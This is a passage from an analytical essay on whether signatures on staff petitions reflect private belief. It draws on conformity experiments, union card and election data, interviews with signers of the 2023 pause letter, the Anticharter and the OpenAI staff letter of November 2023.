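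The size of the majority mattered only up to a point, as in Stang's petitions. Students erred 3.6% of the time against a single opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, and larger majorities of up to 15 added little. Breaking the unanimity had a much bigger effect. When one other person gave correct answers, errors fell to a quarter of their previous level. The dissenter didn't have to agree with the student, since errors also fell, to 9%, when Asch told one of his helpers to choose a line even further from the truth than the majority's.

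Asch's subjects were helped most by another person who openly disagreed with the majority, but a petition doesn't show who declined to sign. An employee who privately disagrees with a letter may have several allies in the same room and not know it unless one of them speaks up. Asch's result with the extreme dissenter suggests that the ally's reason for refusing wouldn't matter much. A colleague who openly says the letter is too weak could make it easier for someone who thinks it too strong not to sign.

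### The same pressure with private answers

Asch's main experiment cannot show whether the group changed what people believed or only what they said, but he also ran a version in which the subject heard the others and answered in private. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* (Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues, 2018) reports that subjects followed the majority on 43% of the crucial rounds when they answered in public and on 12.5% when they answered in private, while people who faced no pressure erred on 1%. Psychologists call conformity that persists in private "acceptance" and conformity that disappears in private "compliance", which is what Kuran calls preference falsification. Here compliance accounted for 30.5 of the 42 percentage points that the group added to the error rate, or nearly three quarters.

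Sowden and colleagues cite a 1990 study that found a different split. People conformed on 58% of rounds in public and 33% in private, so more than half of the conformity remained in private. They also caution that a subject who writes an answer down while everyone else speaks may feel like an outsider and resist the group, which would make private conformity look smaller than it is.

Their own experiment tried to avoid this. They told 22 women at King's College London that they were studying how preparing to speak or type affects perception. Each woman sat with three confederates (people secretly working for the experimenters) and judged shades of grey on a scale from 0 to 100. Everyone typed some answers and spoke others, so nobody stood out. On two thirds of the rounds in which the subject could hear the others, the confederates gave answers about 15 points from the correct one. This shifted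 the subjects' typed answers about 1.5 points towards the group and their spoken answers about 4.3 points. The researchers excluded one woman who guessed the trick, and with 21 subjects they could not establish that compliance was larger than acceptance. They presented the result mainly to show that one person can do both at once.

On a petition, signatures from acceptance would raise s, the share of signers who privately agree, while signatures from compliance would lower it. Acceptance and compliance were both too large to ignore in these experiments, even though the answer about the lines was obvious and people had little reason to defer to anyone.

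### Paying people to be right

Asch's subjects lost nothing by being wrong, so perhaps they conformed because the question didn't matter. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 students at the University of Bern, 202 of whom gave usable data. Each student sat fifth in a row of six, and the other five were confederates who gave wrong answers in six of the ten rounds. Students gave the wrong answer 33% of the time, close to Asch's figure. FORRT's *Studies of independence and conformity*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this study and one from Bosnia and Herzegovina, which found 35.4%, as successful replications. An earlier analysis of 44 close replications found an average of 25%.

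The Bern researchers also paid about half of the students one Swiss franc for each correct answer, on top of a flat 20 francs. Errors fell to 25% among these students. Payments this small therefore weakened the group's influence but did not remove it.

The few earlier studies that paid for accuracy had mixed results. Franzen and Mader describe one in which 90 people had to identify figures they had seen, alongside two confederates who agreed on wrong answers. The best performers could win $20. The prize cut conformity by about half, to 15%, on easy tasks but increased it on hard ones. In another study, 391 people answered trivia questions online with the most popular answer on display, and they chose that answer more often when a correct answer earned money. This is reasonable, because people who badly want to be right but aren't sure have more reason to use other people's answers. The question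 of whether the world needs tools to slow AI development is much more like the hard tasks than like matching lines, so its importance doesn't guarantee that employees judge it independently.

The Bern students' scores on a short intelligence test did not predict how often they conformed. Neither did their self-esteem, and their need for approval was slightly related to conformity among women only. Of the five standard personality traits, only openness was linked to conforming less, and the researchers said others should replicate that result before relying on it.

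### From lines to opinions

After the line task, the same students answered five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics, again aloud and after hearing the confederates all give the same answer. In one version the confederates answered yes to the first question and no to the rest, and in the other they did the reverse.

| Should there be more power or freedom for... | Said yes when the group said yes | Said yes when the group said no |
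|---|---|---|
| the federal government | 27% | 3% |
| trade unions | 72% | 29% |
| the employers' association | 44% | 6% |
| citizens | 81% | 33% |
| companies | 46% | 8% |

The average gap in support between students whose group said yes and students whose group said no is 38 percentage points. Franzen and Mader noted that this is close to the error rate for lines, which suggests that a similar share of students would follow the group whichever way it went. But the gap isn't the share who gave a false answer, because it adds together the distortions in both directions. If half of the students would have supported more power for trade unions when asked alone, then the group that said yes added 22 points of support and the group that said no removed 21, which makes a gap of 43. Nobody asked the students privately, so the true split is unknown. A letter circulating at a company pushes in only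 one direction at a time, so its effect would be just one of the two distortions.

Discussion may change people's opinions more than hearing a row of answers does. Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, asked 58 people for their view of a charged local issue, then either put them in a face-to-face discussion of 30 to 45 minutes or gave them written information against their view. The Bern researchers report that 38% of those in discussions changed their opinion, compared with 8% of those who only read. People in a discussion hear reasons as well as opinions, so some of them may have changed their minds because they heard a better argument. The same may happen when a team discusses a petition.

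### Private and public opinions on a campus

Of these experiments, the one in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* (Braghieri, 2021) comes closest to signing a statement. In late 2019, Braghieri asked students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, online how far they agreed, from 0 to 10, with 15 statements. Ten were on sensitive subjects such as Confederate statues, preferred pronouns and reparations for slavery. The other five were unlikely to embarrass anyone and served as a check. An earlier survey had established which side of each question students thought more acceptable on campus.

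He told a random half of the students that about 200 others would see only averages, and that not even the researchers could connect an answer to a person. He told the other half that the same 200 would see individual answers, and that they didn't need to give their names because the laboratory's system already had them. Both statements were true, but the second could lead students to suspect that their names might be revealed, although he shared none.

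The students who suspected exposure gave answers 0.24 standard deviations closer to the acceptable side. If opinions follow a bell curve and a question splits students evenly in private, a shift of that size would put about 60% of them on the acceptable side in public. The effect was larger for moderates and conservatives than for liberals, so the gap in opinion between liberals and the rest looked one and a half times as wide in private as in public. At a lab, this would mean that a petition can make staff look more alike than they are, and that most of the false agreement would come from people whose views are unpopular there.

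Braghieri also asked whether a careful reader could correct for the distortion. A reader could simply subtract two points if every student added two to their real answer, but if only some do, an 8 may be a real 8 or an inflated 6, and the reader can't tell which. He tested this by checking how well the answers predicted other facts about the students, including whether they would share $100 with a women's organisation and whether, two weeks later, they would anonymously support a petition for yearly sexual harassment training. By one measure, the public answers carried 25% to 50% less information than the private ones. In *Political opinions under pressure*, Orlando gives the range as 30% to 50% for the version that Braghieri published in the *American Economic Review* in 2024.

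Signing is a yes-or-no act, so it reveals less about a person's views than a rating on a scale would. Even if everyone felt the same pressure to sign, the list would not distinguish enthusiastic signers from those who almost didn't sign.

In a second experiment, Braghieri showed other students the public answers and paid them for accurate guesses about the private ones. They guessed the average distortion fairly well but misjudged who was responsible for it. Most failed to identify political ideology as the main difference, and too many expected large effects among white students and men. They also greatly overestimated how well public agreement with certain statements indicated a person's politics. If students misjudge their own classmates, outsiders reading a list of lab employees have little chance of telling who signed reluctantly.

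### Learning what others think

Researchers have experimented with correcting people's false beliefs about their peers. In Saudi Arabia, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott found that most young married men supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many of their peers did. When the researchers told a random group of the men how common support was, those men became more willing to let their wives join the labour force, as measured by sign-ups for a job-matching service. Correcting this misperception, known as pluralistic ignorance, changed the men's behaviour without giving them any new argument about women working.

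Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin's *From Extreme to Mainstream* found a similar effect in the United States. Donald Trump's rise in popularity and 2016 election victory made people more willing to express anti-immigration attitudes in public. The researchers attributed this to common knowledge, since the election showed everyone how many others shared those attitudes. The hint about names that Braghieri later gave his students comes from this experiment. In both studies, more people acted on a view after learning that it was common, so their earlier silence had been a poor guide to what they thought. A public list of signatures at a lab could have the same effect on employees who had assumed they were alone in their view.

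Learning that more people will protest can also make someone less likely to join. For *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Davide Cantoni and colleagues asked university students in Hong Kong whether they planned to join an upcoming anti-authoritarian march and how many others they expected to go. The day before the march, the researchers told a random subset of them what other students were actually planning, and afterwards they asked who had gone. Students who learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought became less likely to go, and those who learned it would be lower became more likely. Economists call such actions strategic substitutes, because other people's effort replaces one's own.

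This result casts serious doubt on the assumption that signatures attract signatures. In Kuran's and Granovetter's models, participation rises with expected participation, but in Hong Kong it fell as expected participation rose. A possible reason is that a march takes an afternoon and carries some danger, while one more marcher adds little to a crowd that is already large. Signing takes seconds, so people gain less by leaving it to others. But signing can also endanger a career, and an employee who hears that 900 colleagues have signed may decide that adding one more name isn't worth risking a promotion. If so, a slowdown in signatures could mean that supporters think the letter already has enough.

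### How much people misreport in surveys

Public and private answers in Asch's experiment differed by about 30 points, and the Santa Barbara students' answers shifted much less. To measure how much people hide in ordinary surveys, researchers often use a list experiment, which lets respondents admit to a view without researchers knowing which of them hold it.

A company could use one as follows. It splits staff at random into two halves and gives the first half four ordinary statements, such as "I cycle to work" and "I have worked here for more than two years". Each person reports only *how many* of the statements are true of them. The second half gets the same four plus a fifth, "I think this company is moving too fast to be safe". Someone in the second half who answers "3" has not revealed which three. Because the halves are random, they should have the same average for the four ordinary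 statements, so any difference between them comes from the fifth:

share who agree = average count in the second half − average count in the first half

If the averages are 2.4 and 2.0, about 40% of staff agree. If only 25% say yes when the company asks directly, about 15% of staff hid their view.

The method assumes that adding the fifth statement does not change how people count the other four, and that people count honestly. Someone to whom all five apply would reveal the sensitive view by answering "5", so they may answer "4" instead. Designers reduce this risk by choosing ordinary statements that are unlikely to all be true of the same person.

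The secrecy makes the estimates less precise. If each ordinary statement has an even chance of being true, a list experiment with 1,000 respondents estimates the share who agree to within about 13 points either way, while a direct question to the same people is accurate to within about three. A single list experiment of this size will therefore usually miss misreporting of five or ten points.

*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) pools three decades of published and unpublished list experiments and compares each with a direct question about the same subject. People's direct answers usually differed from the list estimates by less than 10 percentage points, and on some subjects by almost nothing. This is good evidence that people don't routinely lie about sensitive opinions, so a board that asks its staff directly and properly protects their answers can expect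 fairly honest replies. The Santa Barbara shift, converted to a yes-or-no question, is also a little under 10 points.

Blair and colleagues argue that people misreport when they have in mind someone whose opinion matters to them, think that person could learn their answer, believe the person prefers a particular answer, and expect to be penalized for giving a different one. A survey run by a stranger rarely meets all four conditions, but a named petition that a manager has signed or condemned easily can. The modest average for misreporting therefore describes settings with much less pressure than a lab in the middle of a dispute.

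### Strangers, students and a few francs

The participants in these experiments were mostly students, and the others in the room were mostly strangers, whereas employees know one another and have to keep working together. Franzen and Mader pointed out that pressure might be stronger among people who know each other, or that friends might tolerate dissent more easily. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists some evidence for the first possibility. In the Bosnian replication, political science students conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group. Lab staff who chose their employer because they believe in its mission may feel unusually strongly that they belong to such a group.

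Lab employees have also thought more about the question than the students had. The Bern students may rarely have thought about the employers' association, and the researchers left open what would happen with views that people hold more strongly or identify with. An engineer who has worried about AI for ten years should be harder to sway than a student deciding on the spot. If so, the experiments overstate the influence of colleagues. For the same reason, an engineer who signs against a firm belief has probably faced much more pressure than strangers in an experiment can apply.

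No one in these experiments could fire anyone, and the payments worked differently from equity at a lab. The Bern students earned a franc for giving the correct answer, which rewards independent judgement. An employee with shares gains or loses money depending on the letter's success, regardless of whether the letter is correct, so equity can reward signing something false as easily as something true. We can learn almost nothing about this incentive by paying people for accuracy, and ethics boards would not let an experimenter threaten people's careers or life savings to study it.

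The experiments also took place over minutes, with the whole session in Bern lasting about 40. A petition may circulate for days, during which an employee can talk to friends, read criticism, be asked again and change their mind. Some will be more careful than a student with seconds to answer, and others will give in on the fifth request after refusing four.

Finally, Asch's subjects had to answer, whereas an employee can ignore a petition link, claim not to have seen it, or wait. The figures from the line experiments therefore apply best when an answer is hard to avoid, such as when a manager goes round a meeting asking who has signed. A message in a large chat channel is closer to the campus petitions, where people could walk past.

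## Signatures checked against secret votes, interviews and later choices

Hardly anyone in the experiments on signing and speaking in public had much to lose. A few real campaigns have sought signatures from people whose jobs or careers were at stake, and there is also other evidence of what those people thought. The fullest evidence comes from American union drives, because workers asked to sign a card often vote in secret on the same question soon afterwards.

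### Union cards and the votes that follow

A union authorization card states that the signer wants a particular union to bargain for them. Organisers, who may be colleagues, collect the cards at work, over lunch or on people's doorsteps. Once 30% of the workers have signed, the union can ask the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that oversees union organising, to hold a secret-ballot election.

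In 1962 the chairman of the National Labor Relations Board gave the American Bar Association figures on how often unions won elections, grouped by the share of employees who had signed union cards. The Fourth Circuit appeals court included the figures in its 1967 ruling in *National Labor Relations Board v. S. S. Logan Packing Company*. The U.S. Supreme Court cited that ruling's comparison of cards and elections in *NLRB v. Gissel Packing Co.* (1969), which still governs the use of cards.

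| Workers who had signed cards | Elections the union won |
|---|---|
| 30 to 50% | 19% |
| 50 to 70% | 48% |
| Over 70% | 74% |

If everyone had voted as they signed, unions would have lost every election in the first row and won all the others. Suppose 60 of 100 workers sign cards, all 100 vote, and the union loses. At least 10 signers must have voted against it, even if no non-signers voted for it. If 10 non-signers did vote for it, at least 20 signers voted against it, so s, the share of signers who voted for the union in the secret ballot, was at most two thirds.

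The first row is evidence about n, the share of non-signers who agree. When a union wins with cards from only 40 workers in 100, at least 11 of the other 60 must have voted for it. Some may have been afraid to sign, and the organisers may have missed others. These unions were probably unusual, though, because a union with so few cards has little reason to risk a vote unless it expects hidden support.

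A union with signed cards from only a narrow majority of workers, such as 55%, was less likely than average to win its election. Such unions won 48% of the time, as the middle row shows, while unions won 58.8% of all elections between 1961 and 1970, according to the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to unions. Most unions presumably went into elections with cards from a larger share of workers.

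### Why someone signs a card and votes no

The Fourth Circuit judges thought union cards were hardly better than asking workers for a show of hands in front of the employer. They wrote that many people sign a petition and later sign an opposing one, both times because they find it hard to refuse whoever is asking. A union guidebook for organisers acknowledged that some workers sign only to "get the union off my back". Workers also usually sign before hearing the employer's arguments, and few who regret signing ask for their cards back.

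Other workers sign because an organiser has told them the cards are needed to get an election. They may want a vote without wanting the union, much as some people who signed George Wallace's petitions wanted him on the ballot but not as president.

Threats can also lead people to sign. Four employees of the Logan company swore that organisers had told them they would lose their jobs if they didn't sign. All four had refused, and the judges inferred that others must have given in and kept quiet about it. This is plausible, but it is an argument from silence. A better reason to doubt the 43 cards the union had collected from 80 workers was that it had claimed a majority there four years earlier and then lost the election.

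The Supreme Court agreed that a secret election is the better method but rejected the idea that cards are worthless. It noted that most disputed elections involve groups small enough that both sides can work out in advance how nearly everyone will vote, so ballots don't entirely remove group pressure. It also refused to make officials investigate why each worker had signed, because it thought workers questioned by the company's lawyers many months later would tend to give answers that hurt the union, especially if managers had threatened them. The same caution applies to interviews with petition signers after the side they supported has lost.

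### Pressure on the secret ballot

Employers campaign too, as in one case from the *Gissel* decision. In the summer of 1965, 11 of the 14 wire weavers at the Sinclair Company in Massachusetts signed union cards. The company's president told them that a strike could close the plant and that their age and specialised skills might keep them from finding other work. Two days before the vote, it sent out a pamphlet with a cartoon of a grave being prepared for the company among the headstones of other local firms. The union lost seven to six, so at least five of the 11 signers did not vote for it.

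The weavers voted in secret, so they had no need to please the president or their colleagues. But they had reason to fear the result, because they might all lose their jobs if the union won and the president meant what he said. A secret ballot protects voters from punishment for their own vote but not from what happens if their side wins. If an AI lab's staff voted secretly on a demand that might ruin the company, their votes would likewise partly reflect what they stood to lose. A leader who wants to know how dangerous staff think AI is would learn more by asking that question on its own.

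The Supreme Court cited a study of union elections between 1960 and 1962, including 267 reruns ordered by the board. The union won only 29% of the reruns when the employer had threatened to close or move the plant, but 75% when the employer had threatened to cut benefits or refuse to deal with the union. The second result differed from the first in about two in five reruns held 30 to 60 days later, but only one in five of those held sooner or after more than nine months. Fear may need some weeks to fade, and interest fades if people wait too long. A lab that surveys its staff during a crisis, or a year after it, may get different answers from one that waits a month or two.

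An employer's own poll can be the least reliable evidence of what employees think. At a Heck's store in Ashland, Kentucky, 21 of 38 employees had signed union cards, but the company said its poll showed that most didn't want the union. The company had told employees that it knew who had signed and that someone at another store had been fired on the spot for signing. It also took the poll without promising that nobody would suffer for their answer.

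Employers and unions both say they are protecting workers from pressure. According to the Congressional Research Service, employers argue that workers will sign union cards under pressure, having heard only the union's case. Unions argue that employers use the weeks before an election to coerce people into voting no. The Economic Policy Institute's study of organising campaigns found that threats, dismissals, interrogation and surveillance were among the most common allegations against private employers. It found much less coercion in the public sector, where most of the states it studied let unions win recognition with signed cards alone. Other differences between public and private employers may explain part of the gap.

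### The Cemex rule

Under *Gissel*, the labour board may order an employer to bargain with a union that once had a majority of cards if the employer's illegal conduct has made a fair election unlikely. The board went further in an August 2023 case about the building materials company Cemex. According to OnLabor, a labour law blog, an employer who refuses to recognise a union with a majority of cards must now promptly request an election. If the employer commits meaningful violations before the vote, the board will order it to bargain. By the board's reasoning, the cards are the better record whenever the employer has interfered with the ballot.

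The rule barely survived into the autumn of 2026. In March, a federal appeals court held in a case about a Kentucky distillery that the board had no authority to make such a rule while deciding a single dispute, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sixth Circuit Dumps NLRB’s Cemex Ruling to Police Elections* (2026). In April, another appeals court upheld the order against Cemex itself on the older *Gissel* grounds without ruling on the new standard, according to the law firm Proskauer. A third avoided the question in June, according to Bonett and McGovern's *Cemex Bargaining Orders Survive Two Appeals But Cemex Fate Remains Insecure* (2026). Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review Bargaining Order In Cemex Case* reported in October that the justices had refused to hear Cemex's appeal.

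The board may still drop the rule itself. In August the Senate confirmed the board's third Republican member, and Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift* expected the board to start reconsidering union-friendly Biden-era decisions. The new majority's first reversal, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*, concerned workers who lose their temper on picket lines. The March ruling was based on the board's powers, so it has little bearing on how accurately cards measure opinion.

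### From the factory to the lab

The 1962 figures are the closest available test of staff petitions, since co-workers often collected the signatures and the signers had jobs to lose. They suggest that signatures from a bare majority are weak evidence of majority support. Even when more than 70% of workers had signed, unions lost about one election in four. The figures record only who won, so they don't separate signers who never supported the union from those the employer later persuaded or frightened.

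Colleagues usually push people to sign a union card while managers push them not to, and the two pressures partly cancel out. Petitions can lack that balance. If managers and colleagues both want a letter signed, the count could overstate support by more than the union figures suggest, because nobody campaigns against it. If managers oppose the letter and colleagues don't care, the count could fall well short of actual support. Wire weavers also knew their own pay and conditions, whereas many lab employees are unsure about the dangers of AI and could change their minds between signing and voting without any pressure.

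### Interviews with people who signed the 2023 "pause" letter

People may also sign a letter they disagree with even when nobody is threatening them. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 50,000 people signed it within two months. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), a paper for a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 people, nearly all early signers, to ask why they had signed. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signers in person.

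Almost none of these signers had much hope of a six-month pause, and some thought it was the wrong step. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted any signer had really expected one. A large majority of these signers did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. One anonymous signer had not read all of it.

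Nearly all the signers who replied agreed that companies were developing AI too fast, but probably well under half were worried about human extinction. Their reasons were mostly more immediate, such as misinformation, lost jobs and the power of a few large companies. One signer might worry about phishing emails and another about the treatment of the people who label training data, and both appear on the list as supporters of a pause.

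Most signed because they hoped the letter would influence other people. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought it gave companies an excuse to be cautious. Alan Winfield, a roboticist, said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but that regulators would, and he hoped to get their attention. Baeza-Yates noticed the well-known names on the list and expected them to give the letter "a potential for public impact". Earlier signers influenced him, but neither kind of cascade describes how, because he didn't think their names made the letter right and there is no sign that he feared their disapproval.

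The interviews have weaknesses. Only about a quarter of the people contacted took part, and Struckman and Kupiec described their sampling bias as "unabashed". The interviews took place weeks after publication, when critics had attacked the letter from several sides and signers had a reason to distance themselves from its more dramatic parts. Most interviewees were also willing to be named and approved how the paper presented them, so these were not strictly private beliefs. Still, people seldom falsely admit to signing something they disagreed with or hadn't read, so the disagreement they reported was probably real.

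Most of the interviewees were academics, and probably few of them expected trouble at work if they declined to sign. Lab staff have the same tactical reasons for signing, and they also face pressure and financial incentives, so there is little reason to expect that they agree more closely with the text they sign. A mildly worded staff letter may come closer to its signers' beliefs, though, because it asks them to accept less than the pause letter did. Employees may also read more carefully when their names will appear beside their employer's.

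### The Anticharter

In January 1977 Václav Havel and other Czechoslovak dissidents published Charter 77, which criticised the Communist government for ignoring human rights it had promised to respect. The government treated spreading the text as a political crime. Three weeks later it gathered the country's leading artists in the National Theatre in Prague, where they signed a declaration of loyalty to socialism that denounced traitors without naming the Charter. A similar meeting for popular musicians followed a week later. The party newspaper printed the signatories' names for days, and more than 7,000 artists signed what became known as the Anticharter. Fewer than 2,000 people signed Charter 77 before the regime fell in 1989.

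After 1989 many signers disowned the Anticharter. Some said they had never seen the Charter, which the authorities had kept from the public. Some said they thought the sheet was an attendance list, and others that their theatre had sent them or that refusing would have ended their career. Several apologised. If they were telling the truth, many had no opinion of the Charter to hide when they signed.

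By the time signers gave these explanations, they had good reason to look like reluctant participants, just as they had once had good reason to look loyal. Kuran predicted that people would rewrite their past this way after a revolution, so their accounts are better evidence of why someone might have signed than of how many signed for each reason. Signers' later choices are more convincing evidence when they went against their own interests. Švorcová largely gave up acting after 1989 and devoted herself to promoting the Communist Party, when doing so could no longer help her career. She almost certainly meant what she read out in 1977. The public forgave some signers easily, since Gott went on winning the national vote for best male singer until 2017.

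No AI lab has the powers of the Czechoslovak state. An engineer who refuses to sign can read the letter first, criticise it openly without going to prison, and find work at a rival company. The resemblance is in how the signatures were collected. The Anticharter's organisers controlled people's careers, called them together and published the names, so everybody could see who was missing. If managers circulate a letter they want signed and can check who has not, a high count is weak evidence that staff agree, even if nobody has made a threat. Staff who circulate and sign a letter against management's wishes have more in common with the signers of Charter 77.

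### Which petitions people see

Sometimes a petition gains signatures because more people have come across it. The UK government runs a website where the public can start and sign petitions, and its designers once added a list of "trending" petitions to the homepage. In *Investigating Political Participation and Social Information Using Big Data*, Hale, John and colleagues (2014) treated this as a natural experiment, a change that wasn't made for research but allows a comparison like an experiment's.

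A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because petitions get onto such a list by already growing fast. The researchers therefore accounted for each petition's growth rate and compared petitions in different positions on the list. They still found significant differences between positions. They concluded that a sizeable group of people visit the homepage looking for something to sign, and that many of them respond to the list. In the 2018 version, they added that the list had not raised total signatures per day, but had shifted signatures from less popular petitions to the most popular ones.

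A higher count for a listed petition therefore didn't mean that the public had come to care more about petitions in general. The extra signers may still have been sincere. Someone who sees a petition on the homepage, agrees with it and signs it has revealed a real belief that would otherwise have gone uncounted. In the terms used for staff letters, a prominent position raises r, the signing rate, and may leave s unchanged.

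Visitors to a government website choose among many petitions, and the site doesn't show them which of their colleagues have signed. Lab employees usually face one letter at a time and hear about it from someone they know, so the size of the homepage effect won't carry over, though visibility probably still matters. An organiser who posts a letter in a company-wide channel will get more signatures than one who passes it from friend to friend, even if the staff agree with it equally. Comparing the signing rates of two labs is therefore risky without knowing how many people at each one saw the letter.

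## The OpenAI letter of November 2023

OpenAI's staff letter has by far the highest signing rate of any letter from staff at an AI company, with 97% of employees signing within about a day. No secret vote followed, so the signatures can't be compared with a ballot, as union cards can. But there are several later accounts of why people signed, and two of the most senior signers have testified under oath about that week.

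The sworn accounts come from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which a jury in Oakland, California, heard in the spring of 2026. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, accused it of abandoning its charitable purpose. The witnesses could be punished for lying under oath, but they were recalling events from two and a half years earlier. The other accounts come from unnamed employees and from a man OpenAI later dismissed.

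### From the dismissal to the letter

On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Altman for a lack of candour and removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as a director. Brockman quit in protest (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). That left four directors: Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo of the question-and-answer service Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University.

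Sutskever confirmed at the trial that he had written the board a memo accusing Altman of pitting executives against one another and of a "consistent pattern of lying" (Fortune, 2026). In a deposition in October 2025, he said he had thought dismissal was the right response and had been considering it for at least a year. He also said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

By Saturday night most employees had publicly declared their support for Altman and Brockman, according to SemiAnalysis (2023), an industry research firm. On Sunday Altman returned to headquarters, but the directors instead made Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, interim chief executive. Microsoft promised jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them.

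The letter came out hours after that offer. The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge* lists the Microsoft news at 12:17 on Monday morning, Pacific time, and the staff letter at 6:49. The signers told the directors that the way they had dismissed Altman "has jeopardized all of this work and undermined our mission and company", as quoted in Tech.co's *Microsoft Hires Sam Altman, OpenAI Workers Threaten to Follow*. They wanted all the directors to resign, after appointing two new lead independent directors and reinstating Altman and Brockman. Otherwise, they wrote, they might resign and join Altman at Microsoft. Gulf News' *Reports said as many as 500 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed* noted that Microsoft had positions for all of them.

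The number of signatories rose throughout the day. Gulf News reported up to 500 of OpenAI's 770 employees. *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit* (Zahn, 2023) reported that ABC News had obtained a copy with nearly 600 names. The Decoder (2023) first reported about 650, citing employee Lilian Weng, then 730, citing another employee, Will Depue. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) reported more than 700 by the evening on the US East Coast, and The Irish Times reported 747 by the end of the day. These counts range from 65% to 97% of the workforce.

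Kuran's theory predicts that the last people to sign a petition will be the least sincere, and about 100 people signed this one after more than four in five of their colleagues had. But the letter came out before seven in the morning in San Francisco, so someone who signed at nine may have felt pressure from the 600 colleagues already on the list or may have been asleep until then, and the list's growth doesn't show which. As a rough lower bound, if only the first 500 signers were sincere, 65% of the staff agreed with the letter. Anyone who doubts the first 500 as well has to identify some pressure other than the length of the list.

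The directors did not give way on Monday. A person with direct knowledge of the talks told The Irish Times that the directors were ready to test whether employees would really quit. They gave in later that week, Altman came back, and Toner and McCauley resigned.

The people whose accounts bear on the signers' motives had different stakes in the dispute:

| Who | Kind of account | Position |
|---|---|---|
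| Ilya Sutskever | Sworn | Director who wrote the memo against Altman, then signed the letter |
| Mira Murati | Sworn | Technology chief and briefly interim chief executive, who signed |
| Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley | Sworn | Directors whose resignation the letter demanded |
| Rosie Campbell | Sworn, as a witness for Musk's side | Employee who worked on AI safety |
| Current and former staff who spoke to Business Insider | Anonymous, and known here through other outlets' summaries | Employees at the time of the letter |
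| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Podcast interview, not sworn, one side only | Safety researcher who refused to sign and whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024 |

### The share sale

OpenAI's staff were about to sell some of their shares. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, and possibly other investors had offered to buy them at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. The offer was due to close at the start of December, and the buyers had not yet wired the money. Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" unless Altman returned. That was a journalist's prediction, but a reasonable one, since Bloomberg reported the same day that Thrive was leading investors' efforts to bring him back. The Fortune writer also understood that a venture firm had helped draft the letter. If so, people with a financial interest in Altman's return helped write the text that staff signed.

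Employees who held shares had the same financial reason to sign the letter, whatever they thought of Altman or AI. An engineer who considered Altman a liar and AI a mortal danger stood to lose as much from a failed share sale as a colleague who believed neither. Each new signature also made staying at OpenAI look like a worse financial choice, even to someone who did not care what colleagues thought of them, because the shares would be worth little if most of the company's researchers left.

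Recent hires also had a financial stake. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner before any of his shares had vested, and he said the equity it still offered him was worth close to a million dollars. So it would be a mistake to look for a group of employees with nothing to lose and treat their signatures as the honest ones. Even if such a group existed, comparing it with other employees would reveal little, because only 23 people did not sign and nearly every sizable group must have signed almost in full.

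The share sale gave staff a strong reason to sign even if they disagreed with the letter, but it doesn't show how many disagreed. Signers with a financial interest may still have been sincere. People who own shares in a company often think well of it and of the person running it, which may be why they joined.

Employees also had a financial reason not to carry out the letter's threat to join Microsoft. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), summarising a Business Insider story from that December, described staff as reluctant to move because of Microsoft's corporate culture and the money they might lose. The employees who most wanted the share sale to go through were the least keen to carry out the threat.

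### Pressure from colleagues and from Altman's side

Business Insider's story is the main evidence that some people signed unwillingly. According to Wccftech, its sources, who were current and former employees, said that the threat to move to Microsoft was a bluff and that some staff had felt pressure to sign. The sources were anonymous, and a few complaints cannot show how common the feeling was among 747 signers. The complaints still carry some weight, because the letter had succeeded by December 2023 and it would have been easier at OpenAI to say that everybody had stood together.

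Aschenbrenner is the best-known employee who refused to sign. He worked on the superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that he had not signed "despite pressure to do so". When Patel suggested that about eight people had refused, he answered, "Not that many people." Both remarks suggest fewer refusers than the 23 missing names, some of which may belong to people who were ill, on holiday or out of reach that day. The most senior refusers he named were "Andrej and Jan", presumably the researcher Andrej Karpathy and Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team with Sutskever.

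Aschenbrenner did not support the board. By Monday morning he thought its members should probably resign because they had lost the staff's trust. He objected that the letter did not call for an independent board. He may be misremembering, since the signers asked for two new lead independent directors and suggested names, or perhaps he wanted a board that neither staff nor Altman had helped choose. He agreed with the letter's central demand but did not sign it, so n, the share of non-signers who privately agreed, was above zero even among people who deliberately declined to sign.

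When OpenAI later dismissed him, it offered him the equity, worth about a million dollars, but he turned it down because he would have had to sign an agreement restricting what he could say. Few people would do that, which is a reason not to treat him as typical of employees who had doubts about the letter. An employee who had the same doubts but cared about the money as much as most people do would probably have signed the letter.

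It is harder to tell whether refusing to sign harmed anyone's career. Aschenbrenner said that, shortly before his dismissal, a lawyer asked him whether he and his team were loyal to the company and what he had been doing during the board crisis. OpenAI told staff it had dismissed him for leaking, while he mainly blamed a security memo he had shared with directors. He mentioned not signing the letter only as one of the things that might have annoyed people. In *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz warned that Aschenbrenner's account was one side of the story, but added that OpenAI had not replied after more than a week.

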